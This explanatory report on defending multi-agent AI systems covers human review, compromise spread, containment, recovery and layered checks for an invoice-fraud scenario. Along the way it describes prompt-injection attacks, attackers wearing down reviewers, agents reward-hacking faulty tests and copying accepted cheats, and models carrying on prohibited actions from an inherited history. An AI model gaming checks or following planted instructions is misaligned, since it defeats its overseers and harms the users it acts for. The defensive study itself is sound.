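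People do better when reviewing is their whole task. In the scripted day from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action, and they approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the user's request. Some of those approvals may not be mistakes. Thirty participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was away.

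### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

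Programmers can be just as trusting of a coding agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which the agent's code sometimes had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking about confidence would not have identified the bad reviews. Time spent on the task was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

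A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but apparently only briefly. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

People notice even less when they are busy with their own work. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do ordinary work with agents that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate from a set of CVs, and a hidden instruction influenced the agent's ranking. With only a warning at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything unusual. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Technical professionals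 did slightly worse than other participants with all three kinds of warning.

### Rare faults and approval fatigue

People miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

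Most harmful actions by agents are even rarer. In the earlier monitoring example, 0.01% of actions were malicious, while 39% of the actions in the permission-policy study went beyond the request. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of harmful actions in everyday work than in such studies.

A second reviewer may not fix this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who all see few faults can develop the same bias, which makes their errors correlated. Two reviewers with the same bias would catch less than the 84% calculated earlier for two independent reviewers.

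Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. It probably explains much of the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. It also leads people to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, a setting people accept because they can otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

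Asking a person to review every action can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When software escalated every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so a company would need to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

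An attacker can also deliberately tire the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the software escalated 88% of routine actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with 50 harmless actions, but it began to work with about twice as many.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Neither figure alone shows that users are careless. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests the user refuses. The approval rate is then

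1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of requests. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the harmful ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did when it planted the dangerous command.

Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands or more often need changes. Approval rates leave out actions that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

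An earlier Anthropic study, reported by Blockchain News, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that these interruptions come especially during complex tasks.

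Experienced users seem to supervise agents instead of approving their actions beforehand. However, Anthropic cautions that some may just be changing a default setting they never wanted (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026). The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

### Fitting the work into a day

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day, roughly as in the earlier calculation, and 10 of them are real. At three minutes each, reviewing them all takes

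1,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 50 hours

which would occupy more than eight people for six hours each. The table compares some ways to reduce this, with illustrative figures.

| Method | Review time per day | Real alerts that reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 50 hours | 10 |
| Review a random 10% | 5 hours | 1 on average |
| Group the alerts into 250 tasks and spend five minutes on each | 21 hours | 10, mixed with false ones |
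| Use an automated check that passes on 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 5.4 hours | 9 |
| Use the same check, and also review 5% of the alerts it dismisses | 7.6 hours | 9, and occasionally the tenth |

Random sampling is a poor way to stop attacks because it skips nine out of ten real alerts. Grouping alerts by task initially keeps all of them and gives the reviewer more context, but a reviewer who clears a whole task because most of it looks routine also clears any malicious action in it.

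The automated check saves the most time relative to the number of real alerts it misses. If reviewers catch 60% of the nine real alerts it passes on each day, they stop 5.4 a day. Reviewing all 1,000 alerts would take 50 hours, and it would stop more only if people caught over 54% of the real ones while looking at almost nothing but false alarms.

Such a check also involves a tradeoff between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the filter flagged, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because there were only 52 real cases.

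Reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts mainly helps to discover what the check misses. In the example, the check dismisses one real alert a day, and a 5% sample finds about one of these every 20 days. That is too late to stop the action, but it may expose a kind of attack the check always misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, illustrates the value of also reviewing cases the AI didn't flag. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews.

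Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In the permission-policy study, another group wrote standing rules before the agent started. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were shown, a higher share than the group that was asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because their other rules had already decided some of the actions.

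### Misleading summaries and better evidence

A manipulated agent can leave facts out of its summary or add false ones, such as a claim that the supplier has confirmed the new bank account. Showing reviewers the original data avoids this problem, but the data can be hard to interpret. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

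*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulated approvals in which ordinary software built the description from the tool call, as recommended earlier. This cut the success rate of attacks that relied on a false description from 54% to 3%. However, the simulated approver always compared the description with the task, and a tired person might not.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested different descriptions on people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from invoices. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

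| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a plain statement of the combined effect and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

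Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect plainly ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The statement made no difference for harms that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. People also took about twice as long to review the better screens as the short description, which is another reason to show them fewer requests.

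A second model can write an independent summary of an agent's actions, provided that the agent can't influence it. Anthropic's automated check reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the developers also let it read the agent's text and the tools' results, it did worse on their test cases. A summary can still make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues note that a display in an earlier study helped people find agents' errors faster but also increased their false confidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in medicine, explanations of an AI system's advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

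Planted test cases measure how well the review works. The invoice company could mix false payment requests into the officer's queue, with software that blocks payment if the officer approves one. If officers refuse 60 of 100 planted requests, their true catch rate for requests of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The company could then use this estimate for *d* in the cost rule.

It is less clear that planted cases make reviewers more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven ways to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at detecting cancers than having two people screen each image.

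### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials disagreed about the role of human review at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk (2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. Rojas would let AI tools do the work and report back to staff, and would rely more on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring for protection.

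The two may be closer than they sound. Rojas's approach could count as "in the loop" if the term means that someone is responsible for the agent and can stop it. If someone must approve every consequential action, the staffing problem is real. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agency therefore can't estimate how many reviewers it needs from an agent's accuracy alone.

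The evidence so far favours Rojas on routine approvals. Anthropic ran the test with planted commands and also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

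Phogat's position is stronger for rare, irreversible actions. A person can phone the supplier, learn something the system doesn't contain, and take responsibility for the decision. The experiments mostly tested people reading a screen, so they probably understate what such a reviewer can add. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A randomised trial could largely settle the question. An agency would randomly assign similar tasks to one of two systems with the same staff hours. In one, a person would approve every consequential action. In the other, permissions and monitoring would handle most actions, and people would review a selected few. The trial would need to last for months so that reviewers have time to become fatigued. It would also need to include adaptive attackers and planted harmful actions about as rare as real ones.

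For each type of action, the agency would then count the harmful actions that each system let through and the legitimate work it blocked or delayed. Phogat is right wherever constant review catches many harmful actions that permissions and monitoring miss, but the staff would do more good by phoning suppliers wherever review catches as few as Anthropic's testers did.

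## Stopping a compromise and repairing its effects

Some harmful actions will get past every check and reviewer. The company then has to contain the compromise and repair its effects.

### How a compromise spreads

An agent can pass on harmful influence through messages, entries in shared memory, or the context it copies to a child agent. An entry in shared memory can keep misleading other agents after an operator shuts down the agent that wrote it.

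How long an agent keeps its context also matters. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent with a long-running conversation can stay poisoned from one request to the next. An agent created for a single task forgets everything when it finishes, but if an attacker has altered the prompt that all such agents start from, every new copy begins with the attacker's instructions.

Honest agents that accept false claims also spread them. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected, to distinguish them from the attackers that misled them. It compares a defence that deals only with attackers to one that also treats infected agents. After three rounds of conversation, attack success was higher with the attacker-only defence, by 11% for attacks on memory and 30% for attacks through tools.

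Agents may also have ways to communicate that nobody planned. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One, mini-SWE-agent, runs each agent's commands in a separate container, an isolated space for running programs. But the container software connected the containers to a shared network by default, and the researchers could send text from one to another. Switching off the receiving container's network access blocked this. A company can run the same test by writing a random marker in one agent's workspace and trying to read it from the others.

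### The epidemic model

Whether a compromise grows or dies out depends on how many new compromises each compromised agent causes. If an agent contacts *c* others before someone isolates it, and each contact has a chance *q* of succeeding, the average number is

*R* = *c* × *q*

With five contacts at 30%, *R* is 1.5. The number of newly compromised agents grows by half at each step, reaching about 58 at the tenth step if the system is large enough. With five contacts at 10%, *R* is 0.5 and the compromise dies out. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − *R*), which is two agents here. An *R* just below 1 can still let a compromise reach many agents, since the expected total at 0.9 is ten.

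These are averages. Even with five contacts at 30%, the first agent affects nobody about one time in six.

Wu and colleagues use a fuller model, in which each agent session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed session has received a harmful plan but has not acted on it. The number of contacts is now the contact rate multiplied by the time until the session recovers or is isolated, so a faster response lowers *R*. Suppose a compromised agent contacts another every two minutes and succeeds 30% of the time. If staff take 20 minutes to isolate it, *R* is 3. To bring *R* below 1, the agent has to be isolated within about six and a half minutes, so in practice software has to do it.

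The fuller model also allows for different kinds of agent. Suppose that, on average, each compromised orchestrator compromises two workers and each compromised worker compromises 0.6 orchestrators. The number of compromised orchestrators then grows by a factor of 1.2 every two steps. Looking only at workers would miss this growth, because each one compromises fewer than one other agent on average.

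In the model, the chance that a compromise starts is separate from *R*. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong in a way that could spread, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day has about a 63% chance each day of at least one such event. Making agents less likely to go wrong by themselves reduces that chance but doesn't reduce the spread once a compromise has started.

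Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios to test how readily four open-weight models adopt a harmful plan. They gave each model the history of an agent about to take a prohibited action, with the instruction "Continue". The models took the action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 10% to 90% when someone asked for it directly and 0% to 5% on normal tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash took it in 85% of scenarios with the inherited history and 40% with the direct request.

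Agents seem especially likely to continue a half-finished tool call. DeepSeek V4 Flash took no prohibited actions when the researchers cut the history short, although it mostly stalled instead of doing the task safely. A handover between agents should therefore leave out pending actions or require the receiving agent to obtain new authorisation for them.

These percentages are not direct estimates of *q*. The researchers presented the history as the model's own earlier work, which may influence it more than a message from another agent would. They ran each scenario only once and didn't observe a compromise spreading through several agents.

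### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did observe the spread of reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

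Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

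Marking the cheat as rejected in the record gave little protection, and most agents still copied it. Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts cheated anyway. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

This is probably because an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves working code in the record that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Deleting them seems a sensible precaution, and for the invoice company it would mean hiding a quarantined account number from the agents as well as from the payment software.

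Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not all of this was copying, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test also raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

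Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to office work. An equivalent in the invoice system would be a log in which agents can see that another agent skipped the purchase-order check and the payment went through.

### The containment steps

Operators can contain a compromise in several ways, each of which has a cost if the alarm turns out to be false.

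| Step | What it interrupts | What it leaves | Harm if the step was needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the action | One payment, edit or message | The agent can try something else | A late payment |
| Isolate the agent | Its messages, tool calls and memory writes | Agents it has already influenced and entries it has already written | Work that depends on the agent stops |
| Cut message paths | Spread between groups of agents, including from agents nobody suspects | Harm within each group, and spread through shared memory | Agents act on incomplete information or repeat one another's work |
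| Revoke credentials | Access to outside tools and data, including by a thief with a copied key | Conversation between agents, and requests a service has already accepted | Every task that relies on the credential fails |
| Stop the system | All new actions by the agents | Completed actions and false entries in memory | All work stops, perhaps with some tasks half finished |

Pausing a suspicious payment causes little disruption, so software can do it on weak evidence. Stopping the whole system requires stronger evidence or a very large potential loss. The choice among intermediate responses depends on what the operators know. If one agent looks compromised and has sent no messages, isolating it may be enough. If it has written to the register, they also need to quarantine what it wrote.

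A circuit breaker is software that automatically blocks a type of action once the number of attempts reaches a limit, such as three changes of bank account in an hour. After a waiting period, it may let one request through as a test before lifting the block. A circuit breaker responds in seconds, but an attacker who knows the limit can trip it on purpose. Three fake requests would prevent real suppliers from updating their accounts, so the breaker should block only account changes and let ordinary payments continue.

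Cai and colleagues' design lets a parent agent stop its children and lets the main agent stop any agent, so a compromised main agent could shut down the agents that would report it. Operators therefore need a stop control that no agent can use or disable. They also have to stop an isolated agent's children, which may otherwise keep following the same instructions.

Wu and colleagues recommend similar steps, and suggest triggering them on observable signs such as repeated denied actions or unexpected writes to shared memory. They have not tested how well the steps work, but propose measuring how quickly they contain a compromise, how much downstream harm they prevent and how much they disrupt legitimate work.

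### Defences that treat infected agents

INFA-GUARD builds on G-Safeguard, the message-graph detector described earlier. After each round of conversation, it classifies every agent as an attacker, infected or harmless, relying on the fact that an infected agent must have received the false claim from a neighbour. It replaces attackers with copies of a harmless agent and has a language model remove malicious content from infected agents' replies.

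Zhou and colleagues tested it with misleading answers to quiz and mathematics questions, attacks through tools, and false passages in agents' memories. The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
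| General knowledge questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics questions | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

INFA-GUARD matched or beat G-Safeguard throughout, with the largest gains on tool and memory attacks when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Another defence, AgentSafe, did better against tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, cutting them to 0.3%. In a group of 50 agents, INFA-GUARD reduced the share from 17.3% to 9.2% without retraining.

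It needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it has to observe at least one round of conversation before it can act. Its replacement method suits groups whose agents all do the same job, but a copy of the intake agent couldn't take over from a compromised payment agent, because it would have the wrong role and tools.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes FLP, a defence that tries to find infected agents before they talk to anyone. The test used 128 agents that chatted in pairs and showed each other pictures from their albums. The attacker planted an altered image that agents kept choosing to share and that made them produce harmful text. Under FLP, each agent first rehearses conversations with itself in several personas. If it keeps choosing the same picture and giving similar answers whatever the persona, FLP treats it as infected. FLP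 then deletes the newest picture if the infection looks recent. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half to narrow down where the harmful image is.

With the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B, every agent became infected at some point without a defence, but at most 5.47% did with FLP. In a separate test on 1,000 agents, FLP removed 97.7% of the harmful images but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones, partly because it deletes the last few suspect pictures together. That loss may be tolerable in a photo album, but it would not be in a supplier register. FLP also relies on the attack making an agent repetitive, which a false account number wouldn't do.

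### Why containment is not recovery

Suppose the invoice company isolates the records agent two days after the fraud. The criminal's account number is still in the register, so the payment agent will use it for the supplier's next invoice. Yang and colleagues observe that removing the source of a compromise doesn't restore a system once the effects have reached memory, documents, credentials or spawned agents.

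Agents rarely make such repairs themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each annotated by a language model. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the false belief behind the error, so the problem returned in another form.

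Restoring an earlier saved state would not have helped much either. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. None of these failures involved an attacker. In an attack, the saved copy may also contain the harmful text, if the attacker planted it before the copy was made.

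### The order of repair

Yang and colleagues name four parts of recovery: finding everything that resulted from the compromise, revoking inherited authority, repairing stored state, and checking that the system is secure again. A system that moves money also has to deal with actions that took effect outside the system.

#### Trace the descendants

Investigators start from the malicious email and follow the log's links forward. In the invoice fraud, the links lead to the register entry, the checking agent's "invoice matches" message, the transfer, any later invoices waiting for payment to the same account, and any summary or child agent that contains the account number. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback is complete only for the descendants someone has found. Where links are missing, the company can search for the account number, but this will miss a summary that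 describes the supplier only as having "recently changed banks".

#### Revoke inherited authority

Operators need to cancel tokens derived from the compromised agent's tokens, along with unused approvals that rest on false information, before they repair memory. If a child agent still has a valid token for the register, it could enter the false number again minutes after someone has corrected it.

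#### Restore memory

Restoring the whole register from a backup would remove the false number, but also every legitimate change since the backup. With version history, staff can return supplier 118's entry to its old value and leave the rest alone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general method, which follows the dependencies between memories and actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes only the affected steps. This method reduces the work needed for recovery, but some faults still come back.

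The agents' contexts need cleaning too. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that reverting rows in a database doesn't remove corrupted reasoning from a model's context. An agent that still has the criminal's email in its conversation may propose the same change again. Starting a new agent is the simplest remedy, and Vaid's results suggest it mostly works. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

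The repair depends on where the compromise came from. If an agent is itself malicious, *PropGuard* (2026) discards its response and regenerates it. If the agent's memory is poisoned, *PropGuard* removes the false passages before regenerating the response. If a tool returned corrupted data, *PropGuard* discards the data and calls the tool again if the task requires it.

#### Reverse or compensate for actions

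The company can ask the bank to recall the $48,000. If the money is gone, the company can only compensate, which means taking a further action to offset the harm, such as claiming on insurance. It still owes the real supplier for the goods.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, can cause new harm. If the company restores the payment agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may send it again. A check that blocks identical requests may not prevent this, because a language model often words its second request slightly differently, and the bank then treats it as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent can also regain a permission that someone has revoked.

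The record of completed payments has to be stored where restoring a checkpoint can't change it. Payment software should identify each payment by its invoice number, not by the text of the agent's request, and check with the bank before retrying. It can also avoid some reversals by holding outgoing actions in a queue until the whole task has passed its checks.

#### Verify before restarting

Staff should confirm that the revoked tokens no longer work, that the register matches the signed contracts, and that no queued payment uses the criminal's account. They can then send a harmless copy of the original attack through the repaired system to check whether the same attack would still work. A gradual restart limits the damage if they have missed something. For example, the agents could at first prepare payments that only a person can release.

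### How rarely researchers test recovery

Yang and colleagues find that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. Of the 44 security evaluations they examined, 42 kept the set of agents fixed during a run, so those 42 could not test whether a repair reaches agents that a compromised parent has spawned. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. No error in the 95 failed runs changed a shared or outside system, so those runs provide no evidence on reversing a payment.

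A company that depends on its agents should rehearse recovery. It could plant a false supplier entry in a test copy of the system, let the agents work with it for a week, then repair the system and count the remaining traces of the false entry.

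## Connecting the controls into one system

A company can install every control described so far and still lose the $48,000. The memory software might label the criminal's account number untrusted, while the finance officer approves the payment in a program that doesn't check labels. NIST intends its ten identity principles to work together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, minimal access, fixed access decisions and a policy kept separate from the agent.

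### The invoice's route through nine checks

Suppose the company rebuilds its invoice system. A payment service, which is ordinary software, now holds the bank credentials, and the payment agent can only send it requests. The clerk starts a task that permits one payment of up to $48,000 to supplier 118's registered account.

The criminal's email arrives with the same hidden text, which again fools the agents. The register's software quarantines the new account number because it came from an email, so the account in use still ends in 2093. The payment agent then asks the payment service to send $48,000 to the account ending in 4471.

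| Check | What comes in | Decision | What passes to the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | A connection from the payment agent, with its certificate and the clerk's delegated token | Accept. The agent is in the registry and both credentials are current. | The request, with the verified names of the agent and the clerk |
| 2. Message verification | The signed request and the signed messages it builds on | Accept. The signatures are valid, and the request is new and belongs to invoice 2207. | The request, linked back to the email |
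| 3. Trust label | Those links | Label every value untrusted, because they all derive from the email. | The request, with a label on each value |
| 4. Format and parameter rules | The labelled values, the purchase order and the register | Raise the supplier, order number and amount to trusted, because they match company records. Leave the account untrusted, because it doesn't. | The request, marked with the mismatch |
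| 5. Permission | The marked request and the clerk's token | Refuse the transfer to 4471, which the token doesn't cover. | A proposal to change the account, with the payment on hold |
| 6. Risk decision | The proposal, the labels, the amount and any alerts | Escalate. The value is high, the account is untrusted and the request exceeds the delegated scope. | An approval request that shows both account numbers and the source of the new one |
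| 7. Human approval | The approval request | The finance officer phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, refuses the new account and approves the old one. | An approval for one payment of $48,000 to 2093, valid until 16:00 |
| 8. Execution | The approval and the current register entry | Pay. The details match, the approval is unused and nobody has paid the invoice. | The bank's reference number |
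| 9. Log | Every input and decision above | Store them where no agent can change them. | The refused account number, linked to the email it came from |

The real supplier gets paid and the criminal gets nothing, even though the hidden text fooled the agents. The first two checks correctly accepted the request, because it was authentic. They also supplied the verified links that the third check needed. Without those links, software couldn't trace the account number to the email, and the officer's screen would again show a known supplier and an expected amount.

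The order of the controls also matters. Software filters out forged and repeated messages before they take up the officer's time. The permission check comes before the risk decision because an action the clerk never delegated is unauthorised even if its risk is low. The execution check comes after the approval because details can change once an action has been approved. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a tool alters a transaction after the agent has reasoned correctly. It proposes binding the payment details together from the original intent to the final transfer.

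Most requests don't need every check. A $900 invoice with the account ending 2093 would match the company's records, fall below the limit for review and skip the seventh check. Messages between agents need only the first four checks, provided that every action they lead to goes through the rest. A genuine change of bank goes through all the checks and requires the officer to make a phone call.

### Enforcement points

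A system like this has two kinds of component. A policy decision point works out whether to allow an action, and enforcement points carry out its decision. In the invoice system, the enforcement points are the message router, the software in front of the mailbox and the register, and the payment service. The split is well established in network engineering, as an Internet-Draft on agent autonomy notes. (Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which develops internet standards.)

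The checks protect the company only if agents can't get around the enforcement points. If someone left an old bank key in the payment agent's configuration file, the agent could pay the criminal without contacting the payment service. For each dangerous action, the company should list every credential and network connection an agent could use to carry it out.

Network rules help block routes that the guardrail software overlooks. Aurelius and Vitruvius point out in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that these rules still apply when someone bypasses the software. For example, if only the payment service can connect to the bank, the payment agent can't use a bank key that someone forgot to remove.

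An instruction in an agent's prompt is not an enforcement point, because it may influence the agent but can't block anything.

### The shared task record

Whether an action is safe to allow often depends on what has already happened in a task. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a Slack token. Using the token to post a meeting summary is fine, but posting becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Traditional access control checks only whether the token permits the post, so it allows both.

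The nine checks therefore all need to read the same record of each task, which combines the log with the task's current state. For invoice 2207, the record would contain the verified senders, the links between events, the trust labels, the remaining permissions, open alerts, approvals and completed payments.

The record has to cover all the agents. Only the intake agent opened the email, so a record of the payment agent's session alone would contain no sign of it. Microsoft's design leaves this to the company. Each check receives a snapshot of the current state from the program that runs the agent, and a policy can use only what is in that snapshot. If the program leaves out the trust label, a policy that blocks untrusted account numbers can't identify them. The policy should therefore treat any account number without a label as untrusted.

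Ordinary software should write the record, since an agent that could edit it could remove its own alerts. Each check should read the record immediately before it acts, because a copy even ten minutes old could lack a new alert.

### How one control changes another

With a shared record, a finding by one control can change what the others allow.

| What happens | What changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
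| A request to pay or to edit the register contains an untrusted value. | Software holds the request for a person's approval. | Someone confirms the value from an independent source, or refuses it. |
| A monitor raises an anomaly alert about an agent. | Software reduces the agent's permissions to reading and drafting. | A reviewer finds the cause and clears the alert. |
| A person refuses a request as suspected fraud. | Software traces the request to its source, isolates that source and holds other requests that rely on it. | Staff establish that the source is safe again. |
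| Staff recover from an incident. | They add a rule that blocks the route the attack used, and test it with a harmless copy of the attack. | The rule stays until a review shows that it is no longer needed. |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend several ways to connect controls. Agents should automatically lose permissions when they behave unexpectedly, and staff should prioritize reviewing actions a person has denied. Problems found in the logs should lead to rapid patches.

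Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* links an agent's permissions to its behaviour through four privilege levels. An unknown agent starts at the lowest, a sandbox with minimal access. To take an irreversible action, an agent needs a trust score above 0.95 and consensus. Any increase in privilege expires automatically.

However, a trust score is a weak defence against the invoice fraud. The records agent may have behaved well for years, so its score would still be high when it reads the criminal's instruction. A high score shouldn't waive the approval that an untrusted label requires.

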